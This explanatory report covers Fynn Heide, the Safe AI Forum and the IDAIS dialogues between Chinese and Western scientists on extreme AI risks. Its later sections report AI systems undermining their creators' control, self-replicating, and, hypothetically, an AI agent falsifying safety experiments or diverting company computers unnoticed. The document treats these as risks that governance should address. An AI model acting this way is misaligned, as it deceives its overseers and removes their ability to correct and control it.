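# Fynn Heide's views on US–China cooperation on AI safety

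## Who Fynn Heide is and where his views are recorded

Fynn Heide is the co-founder and executive director of the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a US non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. SAIF is best known for running the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where senior researchers discuss those dangers and sign a joint statement. The work is based on the hope that scientists from rival powers can agree about what makes AI dangerous, and that their agreement can influence governments that distrust each other.

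The fullest written case for such meetings that carries Heide's name is *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). They call the meetings promising because talking could increase concern about AI safety, and understanding of it, among the people around the world whose decisions affect it. It could also help lead to deeper cooperation, such as a treaty or a global AI regulator.

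### From China analyst to convenor

Heide has a degree in politics, philosophy and economics from the University of Warwick. According to his profile on the FAR.AI website, he then researched Chinese data and technology policy at two consultancies, Sinolytics and Trivium China, and at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. After that he became a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he studied technical AI progress and AI policy in China.

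He still held the GovAI post in October 2023, when the first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four computer scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both Turing Award winners, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, credits Heide and Conor McGurk with helping to develop the meeting. A press release from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), lists Heide as the press contact, with an address at FAR.AI. McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta and worked as a consultant at Deloitte, according to his own profile, *Conor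 McGurk*. He and Heide went on to found SAIF.

SAIF began in 2023 as a "fiscally sponsored" project of FAR.AI. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity handles the money and legal side of a project that is not yet a separate organisation. FAR.AI's pages give different dates for the end of the arrangement. *Advancing global action* puts the split in the second half of 2024, while *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), dated 1 May 2025, announces that the move is complete.

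Documents from the months in between support the later date. In September 2024, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) called SAIF "a project of FAR.AI". Late that year, the first issue of FAR.AI's newsletter, which appears under *Join the FAR.AI Newsletter*, described SAIF as fiscally sponsored. SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference, did the same as late as 26 April 2025. The May announcement suggests that the confusion arose because the separation was gradual. The two teams started to transfer SAIF's activities once SAIF had obtained US charitable status, so the separation probably began in late 2024 and ended in spring 2025. The organisations remain connected through Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

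Since Ditchley, the series has met in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (2026), according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Between meetings, SAIF researches AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops, according to the Safe AI Forum page on FAR.AI's website. The IDAIS website states that SAIF takes no funding from corporate AI labs.

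### Tracks of diplomacy and extreme risks

Diplomats classify talks between rivals by who takes part. Official diplomacy, or Track I, takes place between governments, whose delegates speak for their states. Participants in a Track II dialogue may have close professional contacts in government, as long as everyone understands that they speak only for themselves. Guest and colleagues, following a 2015 handbook by Jones, define Track II as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that aims to help resolve a conflict. "Conflict" here includes cases where groups merely think their interests clash. Track 1.5 dialogues bring together experts speaking for themselves and government officials who attend unofficially.

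IDAIS mostly fits the description of Track II, but policymakers joined the scientists on the second day in Venice. The signatories there included Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

SAIF's mission is to reduce "extreme AI risks", meaning catastrophic harms from advanced AI, including human extinction. The scientists who signed the Ditchley statement saw a serious risk that future systems "may escape human control altogether" and thought AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They also worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI for help with weapons of mass destruction.

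The 2023 report by Guest and colleagues is limited to "misaligned" AI, meaning roughly systems whose goals or behaviour depart from what people intended. They accept that misuse can be catastrophic too, but leave it for other meetings. SAIF has not kept to that limit, since the London meeting of 2026 dealt with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The report's arguments therefore need some care when applied to this later work. Rivals have a plain reason to talk about runaway systems, because an accident with one could hurt everyone. But a state may want offensive cyber capability for itself, and Guest and colleagues advise organisers not to dwell on military uses of AI such as cyberattacks. The London signatories partly avoided this difficulty by concentrating on non-state attackers.

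### The 2023 report

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* on 31 October 2023. Oliver Guest was a research analyst there and Michael Aird its acting co-director; Heide was the one author from outside. They wrote it as a manual for people who organise, fund or facilitate "safety dialogues", their term for events where people from several countries discuss AI safety. Most of it consists of advice on running such an event and on the ways it could do harm. The advice is for a particular type of meeting, with four properties:

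- It focuses on catastrophic or existential risks from misaligned AI. If every harm from AI were in scope, the authors reason, participants would have time to treat each one only superficially.
- It includes people from at least US and Chinese institutions. Both countries are among the leaders in building powerful systems, and relations between them are so strained that cooperation on safety is unlikely to arise by default.
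- Nobody attends as an official representative of a government. The authors expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than the Americans, and think this may limit what they can say. They do not regard it as a reason to leave them out.
- Most participants have a technical background in machine learning or in AI more broadly.

Little research existed on meetings of this kind, so the authors based their advice on three sorts of evidence. They began by searching, though not systematically, for past events that brought together people from countries on bad terms and aimed to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. They found three. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, gathered scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms control. The Asilomar Conference of 1975 produced safety guidelines for research on recombinant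 DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A series of Cross-Cultural AI Ethics and Governance Workshops has brought together participants from Eastern and Western countries since 2019.

The authors acknowledge that none of these is a close match. They rely most on Pugwash, although Chinese scientists played little part in it. They argue that the Cold War Soviet Union may be a better guide than Cold War China to China's relationship with the United States today. Asilomar is weaker evidence still. It is a good example of scientists agreeing on safety rules, but hardly of rivals doing so, since by the authors' count only 12 of its 139 participants came from institutions in countries that were not US allies (six from Switzerland, five from the Soviet Union and one from Poland). The cross-cultural workshops are about AI, but they do not focus mainly on catastrophic risk.

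The Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues that the United States and China have held on nuclear security are arguably a better comparison, because they involve the two relevant countries and a dangerous technology. Guest and colleagues mention these dialogues in an appendix as promising material for a longer study, but do not examine them.

The next sort of evidence is the literature on Track II diplomacy, chiefly two handbooks by experienced practitioners, the one by Jones and a 2010 guide by Burgess and Burgess. Both are mainly about ending violent conflict, often between groups inside a single country, but much of their advice is about running difficult conversations and probably carries over to AI scientists. When the authors recommend ways for facilitators to win participants' trust, they add that they do not know how far the lesson applies to safety dialogues.

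For the rest, they draw on their own reasoning and experience. All three specialised in AI governance as it relates to international relations or to China, but they acknowledge "limited experience with safety dialogues in particular". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the Ditchley meeting to 18–20 October 2023, less than two weeks before the three published their report. Heide had therefore just helped organise a safety dialogue of almost exactly the type the report describes, yet Ditchley is not among its cases. The report is best read as a plan from the start of his work as a convenor, and it cannot show whether the plan worked.

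### Heide's own words and joint texts

The public record of Heide's views consists mainly of joint work. The closest thing to a statement of his own is his opening remarks at a workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai on 10 March 2026, which SAIF organised with two Chinese research centres. An account published by one of those centres, CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), paraphrases the remarks in a single sentence, saying that he outlined SAIF's research priorities and looked forward to deeper exchange and cooperation with Chinese experts. This confirms that he personally favours more contact with Chinese scholars, but it includes no argument for why that contact would make AI safer. He also led a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua University that month.

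Heide's arguments are found only in texts he co-wrote, namely the 2023 report and a 2025 paper on automated AI research with Chinese and Western co-authors. Since an author normally accepts what he puts his name to, these texts are good evidence of positions Heide was willing to defend at the time, but they reveal little about what is distinctive about him. The 2023 report uses "we" throughout, so an outsider can't tell which recommendations came from Heide, the China specialist at GovAI, and which came from his colleagues at IAPS.

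SAIF's institutional statements are less direct evidence of Heide's views. He runs the organisation and presumably shares its priorities, but a mission statement is the work of a team. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, has hosted a research stream led by Heide with his colleagues Isabella Duan and Saad Siddiqui. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* describes the stream as a chance for fellows to develop proposals for international agreements and to study verification, meaning ways to check that the parties are keeping an agreement. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* page for another SAIF stream, with Yawen Duan as mentor, covers joint safety testing and crisis management. That page shows SAIF's agenda and only indirectly Heide's. The 2023 report recommended that dialogues feel like a shared inquiry and warned against treating them as negotiations. Both streams go beyond this, as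 SAIF now also works on what governments might agree to.

The IDAIS statements are the hardest sources to use for Heide's views, because a signature shows only that he assented to a text many people had to be able to accept. The IDAIS website lists him as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and a copy of the site, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, adds Shanghai. The ITU report credits the Ditchley statement to all nineteen of its signatories, which doesn't show who drafted which sentence.

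The Ditchley statement, which Heide signed and CHAI released on 31 October 2023, recommended mandatory registration of AI models above a certain level of capability. In a report published the same day, Heide, Guest and Aird described a related measure, a government licence for training the most capable models, but offered it only as a topic for discussion and said that reasonable people could disagree about whether it was desirable. The two positions are compatible, because the report was a manual for neutral hosts and so had reason not to recommend policies, while the statement was a call to governments. But someone who read only the report would think Heide was undecided about government control of advanced AI, and from the statement alone they would think he was a committed advocate of it.

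## How agreement among scientists could lead to action by governments

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for an international network of experts whose shared understanding of a problem influences governments. Guest and colleagues hope that safety dialogues can help AI scientists form one. They write that such networks seem to have helped countries cooperate on high-stakes issues before, such as nuclear arms control, but they make this claim in one sentence with two references. Their advice to organisers mentions, in separate places, the steps by which discussions among scientists would reach a government.

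### From technical talk to private influence

The authors advise meeting organisers to put technical sessions on the agenda, such as ones on new findings about how to prevent misalignment. Technical problems often have a right answer that people can look for together, while political disagreements tend to be intractable. A group that has worked well on technical problems may cope better with political ones. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the Asilomar Conference, noticed that scientists there particularly enjoyed discussing technical fixes, such as organisms that could not live outside a laboratory, and he thought this made them more engaged in the rest of the meeting.

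A technical agenda should also keep participants from bargaining. Many people see AI as a contest in which China's gain is America's loss, so participants may arrive ready to defend a position. Guest and colleagues want them to analyse the problem together instead. They expect this to produce more accurate beliefs about the risks and make it easier to work together afterwards. Facilitators can help by restating a participant's view before responding to it and bringing out agreement before disagreement. They can also ask people to set aside wider quarrels about the United States and China, though Guest and colleagues call this a difficult trade-off because those quarrels are important.

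Participants also need to trust each other, which is one reason to plan shared meals and excursions. They should know how little power some of their counterparts have. A scientist may sincerely agree that powerful models need outside testing, and then see her own company release one without it. Someone who had overestimated her influence would think she had acted in bad faith.

Guest and colleagues expect much of a dialogue's effect to come after the meeting, when participants talk privately to their own organisations. They therefore recommend inviting people who are well connected to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence. Outsiders can rarely observe these conversations, but the signatures on the first four IDAIS statements give some idea of which organisations they could reach. On the Chinese side, IDAIS lists the chief executive of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder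 of StepFun. All three companies build large AI models. Two employees of CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. The American signatories are mostly academics. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only one listed as an employee of a leading American developer, although Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, is listed as an adviser to xAI. If private influence works, it probably reaches China's AI industry more directly than America's.

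### Why publish a readout

The authors also suggest that organisers consider publishing a "readout", a public account of what the participants concluded. It could point funders and policymakers to useful next steps. It could also encourage reciprocity. American and Chinese developers or officials may each skip safety measures because they believe the other side would not match them. A readout signed by experts from both countries would show publicly that people on both sides are worried, giving each side less reason for that belief.

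Guest and colleagues make this argument briefly and without a model. It depends on how likely each government thinks the other is to take safety measures, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a country scores 4 if both countries take the measures, 3 if it skips them while its rival takes them, 2 if both skip them, and 0 if it takes them alone and falls behind. Let p be the country's estimate of the probability that its rival will take them. Taking the measures then scores 4p on average, and skipping them scores 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so taking them is better when p is above two thirds. Two governments that both put p at one half will skip the measures, although each would prefer that both take them. A readout that raised p to three quarters on both sides would lead both governments to take the measures.

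Suppose a country values a lead so highly that it scores 5 for skipping the measures while its rival takes them. Skipping is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p whatever the value of p, so learning that the rival is worried no longer gives the country a reason to take the measures. The reciprocity argument is therefore stronger for runaway systems than for military uses of AI.

A readout shows what scientists believe, while p is about what a government or a company will do. American officials who read that Chinese scientists fear advanced AI learn something about Chinese policy only if they think those scientists have some influence in Beijing. So the public statement can reassure a rival only if the scientists have private influence, or at least if the rival believes they do.

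### Pugwash and Asilomar

The best evidence that scientists from hostile countries can influence policy comes from the Pugwash Conferences. Guest and colleagues, citing work by Rubinson, credit the conferences with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 (which they misdate to 1962) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, adds the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and notes that Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, so he is not a detached observer. Neither text establishes how much the conferences changed. Both superpowers had their own reasons to limit nuclear testing and missile defence, and might have signed some of these treaties anyway.

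Pugwash organisers believed that scientists could, at least temporarily, set aside their national and political loyalties. The historians Kraft and Sachse, whom Guest and colleagues quote, found that such loyalties "proved impossible to relinquish". The belief still gave participants a sense of community, which helped goodwill survive periods of hostility between the blocs. These loyalties may be less of an obstacle for AI than they first appear, because a government may listen more readily to an expert whose loyalty it does not doubt. Agreement among scientists could therefore influence governments even if the scientists are not neutral. But loyal scientists will probably not agree to anything that their own country could not accept.

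Asilomar is clearer evidence that governments can act on what scientists agree on. Its participants published recommendations on recombinant DNA, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and similar organisations in other countries adopted. But few participants came from rival countries, so we can learn little about reciprocity from it. The NIH also funded much of the research and could withhold money from laboratories that ignored the rules. Governments cannot so easily put pressure on AI companies that raise their money from investors.

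### What the scientists agreed

The IDAIS statements are the readouts of Heide's own series, and he signed the first four.

In the first, known as the Oxford statement, the scientists who met at Ditchley Park asked for "clear red lines" without naming any. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it at once. According to the text that CHAI released, the signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits of developers. They wanted leading developers to spend a third of their AI research and development budget on safety.

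Five months later, in Beijing, the participants named the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, and the signatories expected to add more:

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist.
- It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- It should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
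- It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- It should not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted each country to register its most advanced models and training runs. An international audit would check national rules against common standards, and access to global markets would depend on passing it. Silicon UK reported that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines.

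The Venice meeting of September 2024 dealt mainly with enforcement. The scientists proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. If a model passed such a threshold, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system's design makes harm unlikely. An international body would bring national safety authorities together. Independent funds would pay for safety research and for methods to verify the claims of developers and, eventually, of states.

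Futurism found the Venice statement "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might come about. This is a little harsh, since the signatories refer back to the list from Beijing. But people can endorse the same remedy while holding quite different views of the danger, and readers cannot tell from a consensus statement whether they do. The participants may have done the joint analysis that Guest and colleagues wanted at the meeting, or they may have found wording that let them avoid it.

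In Shanghai in July 2025, the group focused on deception by AI systems. The signatories said that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety testing, red lines that an international body could help verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

The London meeting of April 2026 addressed the use of AI to attack others. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. The signatories expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain, within a year, some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Among other measures, they asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds above which a model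 would need testing and a delayed release, and to write those thresholds into a legal compact. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

The five texts show that scientists from both countries could keep agreeing on increasingly detailed proposals for two and a half years. But some demands changed little. The call to devote a third of research spending to safety appears in some form in the texts from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, as one would expect if funders had not acted on it.

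### The red line on self-improvement

The Beijing line against AI improving itself without human approval is the best example of what SAIF does with an agreement. The rule is hard to apply because developers already use AI to help build its successors, and it is unclear what counts as approval. For example, an engineer might accept a thousand changes without reading them. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear and try to supply them.

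Heide is one of the paper's 13 authors. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Isabella Duan of SAIF were the core contributors, and the others are listed alphabetically, so Heide's part is unknown. Six authors worked at Chinese organisations: Fudan and Tsinghua universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the non-profit Concordia AI. Two of them, Xudong Pan and Min Yang, had claimed in the title of a 2024 paper they co-wrote that frontier AI systems had already "surpassed the self-replicating red line". The Beijing rule covers replication and improvement, so by their account AI systems had broken part of it within the year.

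SAIF organised a two-day workshop for 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in several jurisdictions. They broadly agreed on how automated AI research could become dangerous. An AI agent that does most of a laboratory's work might falsify a safety experiment, or use the company's computers for its own project, without anyone noticing. Faster progress might also produce dangerous capabilities before governments knew about them, and thieves could steal a system that then kept improving.

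The group settled on two thresholds. At Threshold One, AI agents automate most of a laboratory's internal research and engineering. A laboratory has reached it when going without the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would.

Threshold Two concerns agents that can rapidly (for example, within a year) improve themselves or other systems until they have catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. The authors accept that AI may never cross this threshold.

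By Threshold One, developers should thoroughly understand how they train, test and ensure the safety of their systems, even when AI does the work. They should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. By Threshold Two, they should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, and protect their software from theft by outsiders, insiders and the AI systems themselves.

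These recommendations are easier for rivals to accept than the Beijing statement was. Companies would disclose information only to their own government, and nothing in the list requires China to inspect an American laboratory or the reverse. Each country could adopt all four without waiting for the other, which largely removes the reciprocity problem. The recommendations are also weaker. In Beijing the scientists said that no system should be able to improve itself without human approval and help. Clymer and colleagues assume that companies may automate their research anyway, and ask what they should have in place by then. They describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", which do not bind any individual or company.

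In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They feared that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. By their account, the industry was approaching something like Threshold One, though their warning does not show that any laboratory had crossed it.

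It would be hard to say exactly when a company meets the definition, which compares working without AI agents with dismissing half the technical staff, because no company is likely to try either. The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure, but a company could leave nearly all its programming to agents and still depend more on the people who choose the experiments and catch the mistakes. Clymer and colleagues suggest also tracking whether agents can do tasks that take human researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find the agents.

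According to the April 2025 paper, most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A company that had started that month would still have been preparing when the 1,300 issued their warning, and would not have finished before spring 2027.

### Whether governments follow

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to look for participants who want to solve the problem, will follow the event's rules and are ready to look beyond official positions. This is sensible advice for running a productive meeting, but it makes the resulting agreement less informative because the participants are not a representative sample. Officials often have to defend the official position, and they answer to people who may not think the problem is urgent. Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people with diverse views about the other countries, but this helps only partly, since a hawk and a dove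 may both have accepted beforehand that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Even a hand-picked group could provide useful information in 2023, because so little was known. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), it had been mostly unclear in the preceding years whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared Western fears of extreme risks. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang removed some of that doubt about the scientists by signing the Oxford statement.

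The evidence about policymakers is harder to interpret. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official remarks about keeping AI under human control. One is from July 2023, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. This was three months before the Ditchley meeting, so IDAIS cannot have been the cause. Officials who later made similar remarks may have listened to the scientists, or they may have been repeating an existing official position.

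The most direct claim of influence comes from Ya-Qin Zhang. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he says that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS results and statements as a reference when forming policies and regulations. He may well know things about Chinese policymaking that outsiders do not. But he is a convenor of the series, speaking in its host's press release, and he names no policy. FAR.AI's report on the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, has a similar weakness. It records that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but officials can easily express enthusiasm to a group that includes several of the world's most famous computer scientists without committing to anything.

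There is better evidence that the idea of red lines has spread. In a proposal for limits on AI behaviour, the World Economic Forum (2025) noted that IDAIS participants had explored a similar concept and published it in Beijing. However, the Forum is not a government, and it noted the similarity without crediting IDAIS as a source.

The two governments have not followed the scientists' example. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discussed that summer's international meetings on AI governance, which came a few months after the London signatories had asked Washington and Beijing to take the lead in coordinating. The divide does not prove that the dialogues failed, since the governments might have moved even further apart without IDAIS, but it counts against the idea that expert agreement is the main thing missing. The Inquirer commentary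 *AI's greatest risk* (2025) had already observed that experts identify shared risks at "conference after conference", and argued that this apparent consensus hides a paradox in AI governance.

A law or regulation whose drafters said they had taken a provision from an IDAIS statement would be stronger evidence for Heide's approach than another list of signatures. If Zhang is right, such documents may already exist in China.

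## How unofficial dialogue relates to official diplomacy

Because only governments can sign the treaties that scientists recommend, Guest and colleagues describe safety dialogues as a "stepping stone" towards deeper cooperation between countries. A dialogue can build trust between people from different countries and widen agreement on whether a particular measure is worthwhile. If the participants conclude that it is, they can work out some of the details before officials take it up.

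The authors did not expect governments to wait for unofficial dialogue. Their report came out just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and they welcomed the summit as a complement to the unofficial meetings they had in mind. At Bletchley, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. In 2023, at least, official and unofficial talks developed in parallel. The scientists had met at Ditchley only about two weeks before the summit, so their statement is very unlikely to have laid the groundwork for the declaration.

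### Who chooses the delegates

The organisers of an unofficial dialogue choose each participant, but Guest and colleagues note that the host of a government meeting can usually choose only which governments or departments to invite, which then decide whom to send. Government delegates are more likely to negotiate than to investigate a problem together. Officials also rarely meet under an agreement not to attribute remarks. Some of the 2023 report's advice therefore does not apply to official talks.

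The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, show how much the choice of delegates matters. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the think tank's China centre, calls the attempt "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation.

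An organiser who could pick both delegations would have avoided the mismatch between them. But if the Chinese government mainly wanted chips, choosing scientists as delegates would only have hidden that for a while.

### Speaking off the record

Guest and colleagues recommend holding unofficial meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they learn but not reveal who said it. A researcher at an AI company could then admit that her employer's tests are weak without being named in the press. The rule can also protect a sensible proposal that some American politicians might reject solely because it was publicly known to have come from a Chinese laboratory.

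The authors are less sure whether organisers should keep the guest list private. Secrecy would lower the political risk of attending and stop one controversial guest from discrediting the others, but it would also deprive participants of the credibility they might gain from being seen to work on safety. One compromise is to name only the people who would benefit from publicity and say that the list is incomplete. IDAIS publishes the names of those who sign its statements, so they give up the protection of secrecy.

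The authors think it is neither possible nor desirable to hide participants' names from governments. Keeping the names from the public can still help a dialogue that aims to influence officials, because officials may avoid someone who has become a political liability. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept away from Pugwash for fear of being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

The authors concede that confidentiality may reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways". They don't give an example, but a company's head of research could, for instance, call for strict testing at the dialogue and lobby against it at home, and the participants who noticed would have to keep quiet. The authors expect the benefits of confidentiality to outweigh this drawback for the kind of dialogue they describe, but not necessarily for meetings between governments.

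Paul Berg invited journalists to Asilomar, and thought this kept the recommendations from looking like the work of a secretive group. Guest and colleagues suspect that avoiding that impression is usually less important than confidentiality. They may be right about meetings where scientists mainly learn from each other, but this is less clear for IDAIS, whose signatories ask for laws that would bind many people who did not attend.

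### Participants with closer government ties

The protection is also unequal, given that Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties. They think the Chinese government has more political influence over universities and companies than the American government does, and plays a larger part in developing advanced AI. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer funded by the central and city governments.

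Besides limiting what Chinese participants can say, these ties may leave the others unsure whether they have heard a personal opinion or an official position. Keeping names from the public does little to protect someone who is worried about her own government, which probably knows she attended and can ask her what people said. The authors point out that Soviet scientists at Pugwash were also closer to their government than the American scientists were to theirs.

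Closeness to government also has advantages. According to Singer and colleagues, academics in China are often main channels for policy ideas and advise senior leaders. Even if a Chinese scientist speaks less candidly than an American, she may therefore reveal more about what her government would accept. This information may be more useful than a frank private opinion, because the reciprocity argument for publishing a readout depends on what each government expects the other to do.

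Experts can be hard to separate from the state, as in the case of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It debuted in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing universities, government-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry. It mainly represents China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, does not test AI models itself. Its leaders credibly claim government support, though its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, a convenor of IDAIS, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council who signed two of the first three IDAIS statements.

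CnAISDA is also some evidence for the stepping-stone argument. Singer and colleagues trace its origins mainly to Bletchley, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes, but they include the Oxford statement among the international contacts that preceded CnAISDA. They also mention a panel at a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after remarks by the physicist Max Tegmark. By this account, unofficial exchanges and a government summit together helped produce a semi-official body. One of the three authors is Oliver Guest, Heide's co-author in 2023, so the account is not fully independent of the earlier argument. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, and only secondarily because it was concerned about safety.

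### SAIF at Tsinghua

On 6 March 2026, Heide took a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Experts from CnAISDA and one of its members, the industry ministry's research institute CAICT, also attended. According to the Tsinghua institute's account, I-AIIG (2026), SAIF's Emmie Hine presented research on how existing governance frameworks could regulate the most advanced AI. Three visiting researchers presented designs for international agreements on extreme risks and ways to verify compliance. A Tsinghua professor spoke about the governance of human-like AI.

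The account lists Heide first among the visitors but does not quote him, so it adds nothing to the record of his arguments. It does show SAIF taking proposals for agreements between states to people who may be able to pass them on to the Chinese government. Nobody in the account represents the American government, so SAIF or someone else would have to take the proposals to officials in Washington separately.

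### The charge of private diplomacy

Guest and colleagues take seriously the risk of a backlash against such meetings. Some observers may think it illegitimate, or even treacherous, for private citizens to meet people from a rival power. Officials may think the participants are trying to conduct foreign policy on their behalf. If a dialogue is badly managed, the backlash could damage the participants' careers and make governments less willing to listen to anyone who worries about AI safety.

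The authors mainly reply that an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone, so everyone gains if the people who build and govern AI, including those in a rival country, understand the dangers. They add that rivals, including the United States and China, have often talked to reduce risks to both sides. They expect these arguments to be enough in many cases.

This reply seems optimistic. A critic can agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and still think the other side will gain more from the conversation. The Pugwash scientists could make the same case about nuclear war, and some of them lost influence anyway, as the authors acknowledge. Pugwash therefore supports the objection as well as the reply.

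Their practical advice is more convincing. Facilitators should make clear that participants represent only themselves, and should keep the discussion on AI and away from US–China relations. Organisers should present the event as favouring no country, and can invite both hawks and doves to make that credible. But outsiders can see that the group is balanced only if the guest list is published, and the authors have given several reasons why organisers might not publish it.

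These precautions suit the technical meetings envisaged in 2023, but they are less adequate for SAIF's present work, because designing international agreements is closer to what foreign ministries do. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security run by Brookings and Tsinghua, gives a better answer for that kind of work in the Brookings podcast. He argues that unofficial talks explore ideas, not policies, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so outsiders can do the exploring and governments can take what they like. Edelman has an obvious interest in defending such work, but his argument explains why an official might tolerate it, or even want it, since a draft agreement by SAIF commits nobody.

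It may not reassure the participants, who can still suffer for having attended. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that Chinese and American researchers are getting fewer chances to meet. She writes that they need to be able to talk without fearing that it will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. Xiao Qian represents Tsinghua in its dialogue with Brookings, and she attended the March meeting with SAIF.

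### Official talks resume

After Geneva, the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years. AI returned to the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting powerful models. The two presidents also agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

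China's commerce ministry announced in September that the first session had taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The session was part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This setting is awkward for safety talks because trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions. Both Singer and his Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argue that the United States should refuse to loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan reasons that a government won't do safety work well if it takes it up as a half-hearted concession.

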